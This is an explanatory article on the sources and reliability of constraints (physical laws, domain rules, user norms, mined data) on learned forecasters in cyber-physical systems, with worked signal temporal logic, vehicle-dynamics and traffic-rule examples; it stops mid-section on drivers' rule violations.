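# Where the constraints on learned predictors in cyber-physical systems come from: physics, domain rules, users and recorded behaviour

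## What a model property is, and the three places it comes from

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers measure and steer, such as a power grid, a robot, a water plant or a city's traffic signals. Many of these systems now include a sequence predictor, a learned model that estimates the next values of some quantities from their recent values. In city traffic, for example, road sensors report every hour how many vehicles passed, how fast they drove and for what share of the hour a vehicle was over the sensor. A predictor uses these readings to forecast the following hours. *LogiC-Diff* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) presents a predictor for Los Angeles traffic, built from 2024 and 2025 records, that uses 24 hours of readings to forecast the next six hours.

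Suppose that a road can carry at most 1,800 vehicles an hour and the predictor forecasts 2,100 for five o'clock. We can tell before five that the forecast is wrong. A traffic engineer would ignore it, but a program that sets the signals from the forecast would lengthen the green phase for 300 vehicles that cannot arrive, taking the time from the cross street. *STLnet* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2020) mentions other systems that act on forecasts, such as a power plant that uses predicted demand to decide how much energy to generate, and an event service that uses predictions of the crowd and traffic to assign police to a big concert.

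Forecasts that break a stated limit are not rare. On undisturbed Los Angeles data, an ordinary forecaster satisfied on average 87.5% of the properties that An and colleagues checked, and 77.3% when they simulated sensors dropping out. Part of the reason is that training scores a predictor by its distance from the recorded value at each hour. A miss of 100 vehicles raises the error by the same amount whether or not the forecast crosses the road's capacity, so the score does not reflect where that limit is.

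### The definition, and a reviewer's question

Ma and colleagues, who developed STLnet to make neural networks respect constraints, define model properties as "the inherent properties, rules, or patterns" that the output sequences of a target model or system follow. They write that most properties are already known or come from users before prediction starts, giving as examples the constraints of the physical world and the rules of an application domain such as robotics. They add that one can also mine properties from a model's past behaviour.

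A property can be known beforehand (from physics or from the rules of a domain), written by users, or mined from data. Physical laws and domain rules differ in how widely they apply. Conservation of vehicles applies on any road, while a rule of traffic engineering depends on how engineers design roads and may fail on a road designed differently.

The origin matters because the definition assumes that the properties are true. In the formal version of the problem, ω stands for a recorded sequence and ω̂ for the forecast, D is a measure of distance between them, and φ₁ to φᵥ are the properties. Ma and colleagues suppose that every recorded sequence satisfies all the properties, and then look for the network parameters θ that solve

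minimise over θ the expected value of D(ω, ω̂), subject to ω̂ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φᵥ,

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∧ means "and". Their algorithm does notice when a formula is impossible to satisfy. It has no step that compares the formulas with the records to see whether the supposition holds. If the road's real capacity is 2,200, the constraint stays at 1,800 and the forecast of 2,100, which might have been right, is out of bounds.

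In the reviews of *STLnet* (2020) published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, the second reviewer asked, "Where do these properties come from? Did you invent them yourself?" The reviewer asked this despite having corrected the grammar of the paper's sentence on their origins. After the authors' reply, the reviewer was satisfied on most points but had begun to doubt the work's novelty, partly because the properties already appeared in the literature. The third reviewer agreed and pointed to a long history of such specifications in research on cyber-physical systems.

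The complaint about novelty partly answers where model properties come from. The kinds of property come from the engineering literature, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who has to rely on them, since other people have used the same forms before. But a familiar form still needs numbers. For example, someone has to set a particular road's capacity at 1,800, and they may have measured it, copied it from a design manual or taken the highest value on record.

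### Writing a property so that a machine can check it

A program cannot check "traffic never exceeds capacity" until someone specifies the quantity, the limit and the hours. The usual language for this is signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about real-valued quantities over time. *STLSat* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for requirements on cyber-physical systems. A set of properties in such a language is a specification. STL formulas apply to traces, which are finite records or forecasts of one or more quantities.

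The smallest formula compares a quantity with a number, as in "flow < 1,800". The words "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" join small formulas into larger ones, as they do in ordinary logic. STL adds operators for time, each with an interval that counts from the moment of checking:

- always[0,24] (flow < 1,800) is true if the flow stays below 1,800 at every hour of the next 24. The symbol for "always" is □.
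- eventually[0,24] (flow < 500) is true if the flow falls below 500 at one or more of those hours. The symbol is ◇.
- "until" links two conditions. An and colleagues use it for spillback, the growth of a queue backwards into the road that feeds it: the flow upstream must stay under a bound until the congestion downstream clears.

On hourly data, signal temporal logic (STL) is shorthand, because over a finite list of values "always" means the same as a chain of conditions joined by "and", and "eventually" means the same as those conditions joined by "or". The third NeurIPS reviewer criticized the paper because STL then reduces to ordinary first-order logic, and the first reviewer asked for a better explanation of the choice. The objection is logically correct, but STL still gives engineers a compact notation that makes the time window easy to read, and a standard way to measure how badly a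 trace fails.

That measure is robustness, a number that is positive when a trace satisfies a formula and negative when the trace violates it. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) starts from the formula x < c, whose robustness is c − x, the distance left before x reaches the limit. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values and "or" takes the larger. "Always" requires the formula to hold at every hour in its interval, so it takes the minimum, while "eventually" requires it to hold at only one hour, so it takes the maximum.

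The trace (3, 4, 6, 5) could represent vehicle counts in hundreds. For "always below 7", subtracting each value from 7 gives margins of 4, 3, 1 and 2. The robustness is the smallest margin, 1. For "eventually below 4", subtracting each value from 4 gives margins of 1, 0, −2 and −1. The robustness is the largest margin, which is again 1, although three of the four values are at or above 4.

"Until" combines the two operations. Suppose the upstream flow is (3, 4, 6, 5), the downstream congestion is (6, 2, 2, 4), and the property is "upstream below 5 until downstream below 3". At the second step, the downstream margin is 1 and the upstream margins up to and including that step are 2 and 1, so the smallest margin is 1. The same calculation gives −3 for the first step and −1 for the third and fourth. The property holds if at least one step meets the conditions, so its robustness is the largest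 of the four values, 1.

Donzé and colleagues prove two facts about this number. First, a trace satisfies the formula if the number is positive and violates it if the number is negative, while zero leaves the question undecided. Second, the number's size is a safety margin. If a trace satisfies a formula with robustness 1, every trace that differs from it by less than 1 at each point also satisfies the formula. For example, adding 0.9 to every value above gives (3.9, 4.9, 6.9, 5.9), which is still always below 7.

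A robustness of zero does not by itself show whether a trace satisfies a property, and papers interpret it differently. "Always below 6" has robustness 0 on the same trace, because the third value is exactly 6. Ma and colleagues count zero as a violation, while An and colleagues count it as satisfaction. The difference matters in practice because a method that moves a bad forecast just far enough to make it acceptable will often land exactly on the limit.

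### Six types of property

Ma and colleagues sort the properties of cyber-physical systems into six types, which they call "not necessarily a complete list". They don't give an origin for any of their examples, but the wording and subject usually make one origin more likely than the others. The table sorts the examples by that likely origin.

| Type | Example | Likeliest origin | Other possible origins |
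|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable range | The traffic volume on a road never exceeds the road's capacity | Physics | Domain rule (design capacity); mined (highest recorded flow) |
| Consecutive changes | In a shopping mall with fewer than five exits, the number of people changes by no more than 1,000 in ten minutes | Physics (people per door) | User (a crowd-safety rule); mined |
| Resource constraint | The total energy that all buildings receive stays below a limit | User (a budget) | Physics, if the limit is the plant's maximum output |
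| Variable and temporal correlation | On a one-way road, if 10 cars pass intersection A, at least 10 pass the next intersection within five minutes | Domain rule | Physics (conservation of vehicles); mined (the five minutes) |
| Existence | At least one patrol car is around the school every day | User | Mined, if a car has in fact come every day |
| Unusual cases | After a concert on a Friday, a nearby mall gains at least 200 people within two hours | Domain rule (local experience) | Mined, given records of enough concerts |

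Hardly any row has a single possible origin, because a property has parts. The capacity rule consists of a form (flow stays below some value) and a number. Physics guarantees that a ceiling exists but doesn't give its value for a particular road. An and colleagues list traffic rules on capacity, the length of queue a road can hold, the balance between inflow and outflow, and speed limits, all of which look like textbook engineering. They write that engineers can specify such rules directly, or that existing tools can infer them from sample data. In their discussion of limitations, however, they state that the specifications in their own experiments were learned from clean training data and reflect domain assumptions. The "physical capacity" in such a rule is therefore presumably a number mined from the data, close to the top of the recorded range.

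*A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) says that guessing requirements about the physical environment by hand can be very cumbersome, and that automated mining from observed data is a way around this. So "constraints of the physical world" are not always known beforehand, even though Ma and colleagues use them as their first example of things that are.

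For some rows, one of the possible sources is a poor fit. Ma and colleagues note that resource constraints can change after deployment and need not match the training data. If the city cuts its energy budget in January, a limit mined from last year's records is out of date, and the user who made the cut is the only good source. For the concert row, the problem is a lack of data. Ma and colleagues say unusual cases are worth writing down because the training set contains too few of them for the network to learn. Mining the same records for a constraint is limited by the same small number of concerts.

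Translating a property from English into a formula can introduce errors, whatever the property's origin. According to the same tableau paper, engineers usually collect requirements in natural language and then translate them by hand, which takes considerable skill in formal methods. In the shopping mall example, the sentence in *STLnet* forbids the number of people from increasing or decreasing by more than 1,000, but the printed formula requires only that the change, Δx, be less than 1,000. Unless Δx means the absolute change, a sudden loss of 2,000 people satisfies the formula.

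### What a property describes and what it demands

The six examples also differ in whether they are descriptive, stating what the system does, or normative, stating what it ought to do. Their origins only partly explain this difference. The capacity rule is descriptive, while the rule about the patrol car is normative because it sets a duty that the police may fail to meet.

This difference is serious for a predictor. If every patrol car is busy at an accident across town one Thursday, an accurate forecast for the school is zero cars. Software that corrects the forecast to satisfy the rule will predict one car, and the dispatcher won't be warned that the rule is about to be broken. The same rule would do no harm in a program that plans the patrols, because its output is a decision and should respect the duty.

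The English wording of a property is a poor guide to where it comes from. Ma and colleagues use "should" for the patrol car and also for the ten cars at the second intersection, where it can only express an expectation because drivers have no duty to continue down the road. An STL formula gives no hint at all, because "always[0,24] (x < c)" looks the same whether c is a physical limit or a legal one. An and colleagues list one rule that traffic flow cannot exceed capacity and another that a vehicle's speed in a zone stays within the limit there. Drivers routinely break the speed limit, so a speed forecast that never exceeds it will be wrong on many roads.

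A norm sometimes becomes a fact. If the dispatcher reliably sends a car whenever none is due, "at least one car every day" is a true description of the school's street for as long as the dispatcher keeps doing so. Similarly, an energy limit is a norm if it is a budget, but a fact if the equipment cuts off the supply at that level. You therefore need to know the system, as well as the formula, to tell whether a property is a norm or a description. Physics supplies only descriptions, users mostly supply norms, and domain rules can be either. Mining recorded behaviour yields descriptions of the past, including any bad practices it contained.

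### Reliability and completeness

How far anyone can trust a set of properties depends partly on reliability, the degree to which a stated property is true of the system in the conditions where people use it. Those conditions are the most important part of the definition. Suppose the capacity of 1,800 was correct when the city measured it. If the city then adds a lane, the property becomes false and will exclude correct forecasts. If roadworks close a lane and halve the capacity, the property stays true but is no longer much use, because an impossible forecast of 1,500 still passes the check.

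Reliability alone is a poor thing to maximise, because a property can easily be made reliable by loosening it. "Fewer than a million vehicles an hour" will hold on every road, but it excludes nothing that a predictor would plausibly output.

Completeness is the degree to which the whole set covers everything that matters for safe use. A forecast of zero vehicles at every hour satisfies the capacity rule with a robustness of 1,800, the highest value that any possible traffic could reach, but it would be disastrous to control the signals with it. A second rule that requires a minimum flow at rush hour excludes that forecast but still allows others that are equally bad. Nobody can simply calculate how complete a set is, because that would require a full list of what matters, and no such list exists.

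Computers can check whether a set of requirements is consistent, meaning that all of them can hold together. *STLSat* addresses this problem and recommends such checks especially for mined specifications, which may contain noise, redundancies or contradictions. The check is useful because no forecast can satisfy a contradictory set. But every requirement in a consistent set can still be false, so passing the check is little evidence that the set is reliable.

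An and colleagues write that the behaviour of any logic-guided method depends on the "correctness and completeness" of its specifications, and they varied both. Wider bounds and the loss of a moderate fraction of the rules did little harm to their forecaster, but overly tight, mismatched or contradictory rules noticeably degraded it. They conclude that missing guidance does less harm than misleading guidance. This is good evidence about average performance but weaker evidence about safety. A missing rule about concerts would barely change an average over millions of hours, but it could still leave the police short of officers on the evening of a concert.

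*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a literature survey covering a wider range of systems, reaches a related conclusion that whether a system complies with its safety specification depends mainly on the quality of the requirements and of the evidence behind them. The evidence for a property of a forecast is a measurement, a theorem, a user's statement or past data, depending on where the property comes from.

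The harm a bad property does also depends on how it is used. An engineer can build it into training as a penalty on forecasts that violate it, or apply it afterwards as a correction that replaces a violating forecast with the nearest one that satisfies it (a projection). *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) instead uses STL as a monitor, which leaves the forecast unchanged and raises an alarm.

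## The case for physical constraints

The best argument for taking constraints from physics is that a physical law holds in states nobody has recorded. If a plant's water tank has never been more than 80% full, a limit mined from the plant's records would rule out a level of 95%. The water balance applies at 95% just as it does at 40%, because water that flows in and doesn't flow out has to stay in the tank.

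Training on a physical law also requires no labels, the correct answers that people attach to training examples. *Physics-informed Convolutional Neural Networks for Temperature Field Prediction of Heat Source Layout* (2021) compared a network trained only on the physics of heat with networks trained on 500 to 8,000 labelled cases. The network trained without labels was nearly as precise as the one trained on 4,000 labelled cases.

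Physical laws do not change with habits or policy. When a city introduces a toll, drivers change their routes and last year's traffic patterns no longer hold. But the number of vehicles entering a junction still equals the number leaving plus any increase in the number inside it.

These advantages apply to the law itself, but a predictor needs a formula for a particular tank, car or robot arm, including numerical values that the law doesn't provide.

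### Conservation laws

For a tank with straight sides, the base area times the change in level equals the inflow minus the outflow, times the length of the step:

A(hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) = (q_in − q_out)Δt.

If a tank has a base of 10 m², an inflow of 0.5 m³ a minute and an outflow of 0.3 m³ a minute, its level rises by 2 cm a minute. A forecast that predicts those flows and a rise of 5 cm a minute is physically impossible.

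Signal temporal logic handles equations poorly because of how it defines robustness, the margin by which a trace satisfies a formula. An equation's robustness is zero when its two sides are equal and negative otherwise, so even a perfect forecast scores zero. Engineers therefore have to write a physical law with a tolerance, as in "always, the two sides differ by less than ε". They choose ε to cover sensor error, so even a conservation law written this way includes a number that comes from measurement.

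Building the law into the network removes the need for a tolerance. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) did this for a climate model in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*. Such models are too coarse to show individual clouds, so a network can estimate how clouds and convection redistribute heat and water in each column of air. Earlier networks of this kind did not conserve energy exactly. The energy they create from nothing may exceed the projected warming effect of greenhouse gases, so they are unsafe for long climate projections.

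Beucler and colleagues simulated two years of climate on a planet covered by water. They trained a neural network on 42 million samples from the first year and tested it on another 42 million from the second. The network takes 304 numbers describing a column of the atmosphere and returns more than 200. Four laws relate the inputs to the outputs, one each for energy, water, longwave radiation and shortwave radiation. If x is the input and y the output, the laws can be written as one matrix equation, C[x; y] = 0, where each row of C represents one law.

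The shortwave row is the easiest to follow. Sunlight that enters at the top of the column and doesn't reach the surface must have heated the air on the way down. The ordinary part of the network therefore predicts the flux at the top, SWₜ, and the heating sw in each of 30 layers of air. A fixed calculation at the end of the network then gives the flux at the surface:

SWₛ = SWₜ − Σ sw_z δp_z, summed over the 30 layers z,

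where δp_z weights each layer by its thickness in pressure. Similar calculations handle the other three laws. Training runs through all of them, so the network learns with the laws already in place.

Beucler and colleagues also tried a softer method, adding a penalty for violations to the training error. As they increased the penalty's weight, violations fell but the prediction error rose. The fixed calculations did better, satisfying the laws to within about a billionth of a percent with an average error within 3% of the best unconstrained network's.

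Meeting a law exactly doesn't make the individual outputs accurate. If the true values and the forecast both obey the equation, the forecast's errors must cancel. A tank forecast can overestimate both the inflow and the outflow by 0.1 m³ a minute and still balance. In the climate network, errors were larger in the outputs that came from the fixed calculations. The extra error moved when the researchers calculated the outputs at a different height in the atmosphere, and disappeared when they gave those outputs more weight in training.

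It is less clear whether a predictor constrained by the law is also reliable in unrecorded states. *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (Beucler, Rasp and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, claimed that constraints help a network generalise to conditions such as global warming. The later paper cautions that conservation does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training set, for example in the tropics of a warmer climate. The number of equations alone makes this plausible, because four laws determine only four of the outputs, and the other 200 or so still depend on what the network learned from the old climate.

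### Equations of motion

An equation of motion restricts how a position can change over time. In an early demonstration, Stewart and Ermon (2016), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, used this restriction to train a network without labels. They filmed 65 throws of a pillow, 602 images in all, and trained the network to estimate the pillow's height in each image. They took its estimates for five consecutive images, fitted the nearest parabola with the curvature that gravity produces, and penalised the distance between the estimates and the parabola. On new images, the estimates had a correlation of 90.1% with the true heights, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labelled images.

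Their second experiment, with a man walking at constant speed, shows that a physical law can be too weak a constraint on its own. A network that returns the same position for every image satisfies "constant speed", and theirs always learned to do this until they added a reward for varied outputs and limited the outputs' range.

For vehicles, Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, put the equations into the last layer of the network. The network predicts what the driver does, an acceleration a and a steering angle γ, for every tenth of a second over six seconds. The layer clips these to 8 m/s² and 45°, then calculates the movement. If l_f and l_r are the distances from the car's centre to its front and rear axles, v its speed and ψ its heading, then each step is:

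- β = arctan(tan γ · l_r / (l_f + l_r)), the angle between the heading and the direction of travel
- the heading changes by (v / l_r) sin β · Δt
- the speed changes by a · Δt
- the position moves by v · Δt in the direction ψ + β.

If its axles are each 1.4 m from its centre of mass, a car travelling at 10 m/s with its wheels turned 5° changes its heading by about 1.8° in a tenth of a second. It can't slide sideways or spin on the spot, whatever the network predicts.

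Cui and colleagues, then at Uber's self-driving unit, trained and tested models on 240 hours of driving in several American cities. They counted a forecast as infeasible if it contained a turn tighter than the vehicle's minimum turning radius, which is about 3 m for a midsize saloon.

| Predictor | Position error at 6 s | Heading error at 6 s | Infeasible forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without constraints | 4.25 m | 7.69° | 26.0% |
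| Network with the vehicle equations | 4.21 m | 4.92° | 0% |
| Network restricted to a constant turning rate and acceleration | 4.61 m | 8.68° | 0% |
| Network restricted to a constant velocity | 5.79 m | 8.00° | 0% |
| Current motion continued, with no learning | 10.58 m | 18.88° | 0% |

The zero in the second row is expected because the layer's steering limit prevents the turns that the test counts. Part of the 26% comes from errors in calculating headings from predicted positions, which are common when a car is almost stationary. The lower heading error is therefore stronger evidence for the equations than the feasibility figures are. Those figures also don't establish accuracy, since the method in the last row made no infeasible forecasts but was off by more than 10 m.

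### Equipment limits

A machine's own limits are usually easier to write down. If a robot joint can turn at no more than 2 radians a second, the formula is always(|joint speed| ≤ 2), and a forecast that moves the joint by 0.3 radians in a tenth of a second violates it. A network's last layer can also enforce the limit. It passes a raw output z through the function tanh, which stays between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by the limit, so the predicted speed, 2·tanh(z), is never out of range.

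Torque limits are harder to check because the torque needed depends on the load. Holding a 2 kg object at the end of a weightless, horizontal half-metre arm takes 2 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 9.8 newton-metres. A 4 kg object takes twice that. If the motor can deliver at most 15 newton-metres, a forecast that the arm stays still is physically possible with the first object but not the second. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. So even when the motor's limit is known exactly, a program may be unable to check whether a forecast respects it.

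### A turning car on three roads

To follow a bend of radius R at speed v, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. On a flat road the tyres can supply at most μg, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The property is always(v²/R ≤ μg), so the radius must be at least v²/(μg).

Suppose the friction coefficient μ is 0.8 on a dry road, 0.4 on a wet one and 0.1 on ice. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the smallest possible turning radius is about 51 m on the dry road, 102 m on the wet one and 408 m on ice. If a forecast takes the car round a bend with an 80 m radius, the car needs a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s². The forecast's robustness, which is the lateral acceleration that friction allows minus the 5 m/s² needed, is 2.8 m/s² on the dry road, −1.1 m/s² on the wet one and −4.0 m/s² on ice.

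The same law applies in all three cases, but the property is only as reliable as the estimate of μ. A predictor that still uses μ = 0.8 in the rain will accept a forecast in which the car stays in its lane, when the real car would slide out of it. If it used the value for ice when the road was dry, it would reject almost every correct forecast of a bend.

Uber's vehicle layer doesn't model this property. Its turning limit doesn't depend on speed, so it would allow a 3 m turn at 20 m/s, which needs about 14 times the acceleration of gravity. Its equations assume that the wheels never slip, which Cui and colleagues justify with earlier work on normal driving. The 8 m/s² limit on acceleration does imply a friction coefficient of about 0.82, which corresponds to a dry road. On ice, braking would be closer to 1 m/s².

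### How a true law produces a false property

Friction changes with the weather, while other parameters, such as another car's axle distances, are fixed but hard to measure. According to *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025), estimating such dimensions from a vehicle's past motion can introduce noise and make the forecasts worse.

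A test can also fail to detect a wrong coefficient. The free-fall formula that Stewart and Ermon print lacks the factor ½ in front of the acceleration. A network trained on it would predict heights twice as large as the real ones, but its predictions would correlate with the true heights exactly as well as if the formula were correct.

The pillow example also shows the effect of omitting a force from a constraint. Gravity alone would accelerate all objects equally, but air resistance slows a pillow more than a stone. For conservation laws, the equivalent mistake is to treat an open system as closed. If the tank above leaks 0.05 m³ a minute, its level rises by 90 cm in an hour, while the formula requires 120 cm. Similarly, a count of the vehicles between two road sensors will be wrong if it ignores cars entering or leaving a car park on that stretch.

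Sometimes the whole equation is wrong for the object. *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) tested equations for pedestrians by measuring how closely each could reproduce recorded walks. An equation that allows movement only in the direction a person faces, as for a wheeled robot, had an average error of 0.521 m. The error was 0.0002 m for an equation that limits acceleration but allows it in any direction. *ParkDiffusion* (2025), a predictor for car parks, uses a partly learned equation for pedestrians because their movement is more complex. Learning part of the equation gives up some of the independence from data that made physics attractive.

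Sensor noise causes a different problem, because it can make the records violate a property that is true. Baden and colleagues found that 27.0% of the recorded trajectories in Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 traffic scenes, broke their limits on acceleration or curvature. One vehicle appeared to accelerate at 202 m/s², about 20 times gravity. These violations contradict STLnet's assumption that every recorded sequence satisfies every property. They also distort the scoring, because a predictor that doesn't reproduce an impossible jump has a larger error against the record. The network with physical limits had an average error of 0.90 m, compared with 0.82 m for a retrained version without them, and some of that gap is probably due to noise that the network with limits was right not to reproduce.

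### Measuring the harm of wrong physics

A physics-informed neural network trains by reducing the residual, the amount by which its output fails to satisfy a given equation. In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) measured the effect of starting with a wrong coefficient in that equation. One test was the flow of fluid in a square box with a sliding lid. The coefficient was the Reynolds number, which measures the fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity. Its correct value was 400.

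Setting a parameter in the flow equation 5% to 100% too high changed the predicted flow by 26% to 71%. The training loss, the usual sign of successful training, could not be used to detect the error because it stayed between 0.0071 and 0.0089, against 0.0088 for networks with the correct value. The harm depends heavily on the equation. In Burgers' equation, a simpler model of a moving fluid, errors in the coefficient changed the solution by only 0.6% to 8.0%.

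Not all of the 26% to 71% change is due to the wrong coefficient, since networks with identical settings also differ when they start from different random values. McShannon and Dietrich (2026) report in an earlier paper, *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, an average change of 32% for a 5% error in the coefficient and 26% for a 10% error, with a spread of almost 20 points in each case. The result for doubling the coefficient, a 71% change with a spread of 12 points, is much more convincing.

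Their later paper offers a check on the finished network. If the residual has the form A − νB, where ν is the coefficient, then the value that best fits the network's own output is

ν̂ = AᵀB / BᵀB.

For the box of fluid, networks labelled with a Reynolds number of 100 but trained with 150 gave values from 149 to 152. On Burgers' equation, the check caught every error of 2% or more, with false alarms on 3 of 300 correct networks. The check is a good way to find typing mistakes and mix-ups of units. It can't find a bad measurement, because a laboratory that measured the viscosity wrongly would have used the same wrong value in training and in the documentation.

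These networks had no recorded data that could conflict with the equation. Most predictors in cyber-physical systems do, so the weight on the physics penalty matters. *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation* (2026) shows mathematically that, under a misspecified law, a heavier penalty makes predictions less sensitive to noise in the data but leaves a systematic bias, so an intermediate weight is best. *SciML in the Wild* (2026) examined a more extreme case, a physics-style penalty on data from 23 countries in a field with no real physical law. It lists crises and policy shocks among the reasons such penalties can make predictions worse, because these events break the smoothness that the penalties assume.

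### Physical violations by learned models of the world

Physical constraints need care because the physics can be wrong, but leaving them out can produce impossible forecasts. Baden and colleagues found that 88% of the forecasts from HPTR, a strong trajectory predictor with no physical limits, contained at least one infeasible step. With the limits built in, the figure was zero. HPTR's rate was far above the 27% in the records, so it can't have been merely reproducing the sensor noise at the rate it occurred.

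The same concern applies to world models, which learn how an environment changes so that a robot can predict the result of an action before taking it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that purely data-driven approaches do not necessarily guarantee physical consistency. One test is to forecast two seconds ahead in a single step, forecast the same interval in two one-second steps, and compare the results. If the state contains all the information needed for the prediction, the two forecasts should agree, and if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement does not show that either is right, because a model that always predicts no movement would also pass.

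Shikhman developed this test for learned simulators in 2026. According to McShannon and Dietrich, Shikhman found that a simulator's error in predicting states can fall while its results on structural tests get worse. A lower prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a model follows physics more closely.

### Impossible, unusual or merely in dispute

A program that checks a robot's planned movement can flag it for several reasons, only some of them physical. Suppose a joint's maximum speed is 2 radians a second and its fastest recorded movement is 1.2. A forecast of 3 is physically impossible, while a forecast of 1.5 is unusual but within the joint's limit. If the forecast is 1 and a learned model predicts 0.5, either could be wrong.

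*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) argues for keeping these grounds apart and tests what happens when a monitor combines them. The test used PushT, a task in which a robot moves a block with a round pusher. It compared 700 recorded stretches of 3.2 seconds with 5,250 others that had been altered, for example by delaying the pusher's positions or reversing part of its sequence of goals. Each score was evaluated by its AUC, the chance that a random altered stretch scores higher than a random untouched one, where 0.5 is guessing.

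Disagreement with a learned model of the pusher's movement was the best score for detecting altered movements, at 0.982. A score for unusually large changes in position reached 0.592. Taking the maximum of several scores gave 0.957, worse than the best single score, because each added score can also raise false alarms on ordinary movements. According to Or, a monitor should record every score, but testing should determine what triggers the alarm.

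The numbers provide little evidence about what is physically possible. Or states that the altered stretches carry no label of infeasibility, and many of them may be movements the robot could make. None of the scores was a platform limit. Each alteration also changed only the positions or only the goals, creating the kind of mismatch that a learned model of their relationship will detect. The results come from a single run.

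### A collision obeys every law

Even a perfect set of physical constraints would leave out most of what matters for safety. When two cars collide, momentum is conserved and neither car exceeds the friction limit of its tyres before the impact. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its software was wrong about the situation and began to pull over, which was well within the car's physical abilities, instead of staying still.

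Equipment limits don't fill the gap, because they describe what a machine can do rather than what a person can survive. The same survey mentions a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that the company's humanoid robots could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. A predictor could forecast a blow that hard without breaking any limit on the robot's joints.

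A rule against collisions belongs in the program that plans a robot's movements. If it were built into the predictor, it would suppress warnings of real collisions. The rule might set a minimum distance from people, and physics can help calculate how far the robot travels while braking. Safety engineers decide how much risk to accept at that distance.

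## The case for rules of the domain

Traffic law, safety standards and clinical guidelines cover much of what physics leaves out. A car can physically follow a lorry at 100 km/h with a gap of two metres, but German traffic law forbids it. Such rules often reflect lessons from accidents. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) quotes German figures for 2019 in which keeping too little distance caused 16.1% of car accidents and mistakes over priority caused 17.6%. A predictor trained on ordinary driving would learn little about the danger of following too closely, because most drivers who do so arrive unharmed.

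Many people can also criticise these rules before anyone builds them into software. The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot installations, using experience gained since the first edition in 2011 (ISO, 2025). Robot manufacturers, regulators, employers and trade unions could take part in the drafting. The rules that plant engineers write for their own pumps and valves rarely get that much scrutiny.

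Domain rules also bind the people who operate the system. A driver who breaks traffic law faces a fine, and a hospital that departs from a clinical guideline may have to explain why. Operators therefore have a reason to want software that follows the rules even when they are inconvenient. This argument is weaker for standards than for laws, because ISO's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. They also have to be bought, and The Robot Report gives a US price of $244 for the new edition.

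### From a statute to a formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned German motorway rules into formulas in four steps. For the rule on following distance, the steps were:

1. **Find the legal text.** Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely if it suddenly brakes.
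2. **Restate it precisely in ordinary language.** The researchers used court decisions and advice from lawyers. Their version adds an exception: if another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the driver behind has a fixed time to restore it, which they set at three seconds. Lawyers can check this version because it contains no mathematics.
3. **Define the terms.** A program needs a test for "in the same lane", "in front of", "cuts in" and "safe distance". A car cuts in, for example, if it occupies more than one lane, overlaps the follower's lane and points towards it.
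4. **Write the formula.** The researchers used metric temporal logic, a relative of STL that combines true-or-false statements. Their version can also look back in time.

With the names of the terms simplified, the result is:

always(same lane ∧ other car in front ∧ ¬once[0,3](a cut-in began) → gap > d_safe).

The operator "once[0,3]" means "at some moment in the last three seconds". A cut-in begins when a car is cutting in now but was not a moment earlier. A car can straddle two lanes for a long time, so if the formula only checked whether a car had been cutting in during the last three seconds, the follower's three seconds would restart at every moment until the other car finished.

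The safe distance is the follower's braking distance, minus the leader's braking distance, plus the distance the follower travels before reacting:

d_safe = v_f²/(2b_f) − v_l²/(2b_l) + v_f·t.

Here v_f and v_l are the speeds of the follower and leader, b_f and b_l are their maximum decelerations, and t is the follower's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set b_f to 10 m/s², b_l to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the distance is 38.6 − 36.7 + 8.3, or about 10.2 m.

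Suppose a car cuts in at that speed and leaves a gap of 6 m. The follower complies with the rule for the first three seconds, whatever the gap. If the gap has grown to only 9 m after that, the follower violates the rule by 1.2 m.

Few driving instructors would call 10 m a safe distance at 100 km/h. A German rule of thumb sets the distance in metres at half the speedometer reading, which gives 50 m. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets the braking strength in a similar formula so that the distance roughly matches this rule. Changing only the reaction time in the first formula, from 0.3 seconds to 1 second, raises the distance from 10.2 m to 29.6 m. The statute specifies none of these numbers, so it is compatible with all of them. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, note that the law also doesn't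 clearly define the strongest braking, which can change with the road surface. The legal rule therefore depends on uncertain friction, as the turning car in the previous section did.

### How often drivers break the formalised rules

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas against several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Nearly all the recordings came from highD, a collection of drone footage of German motorways.

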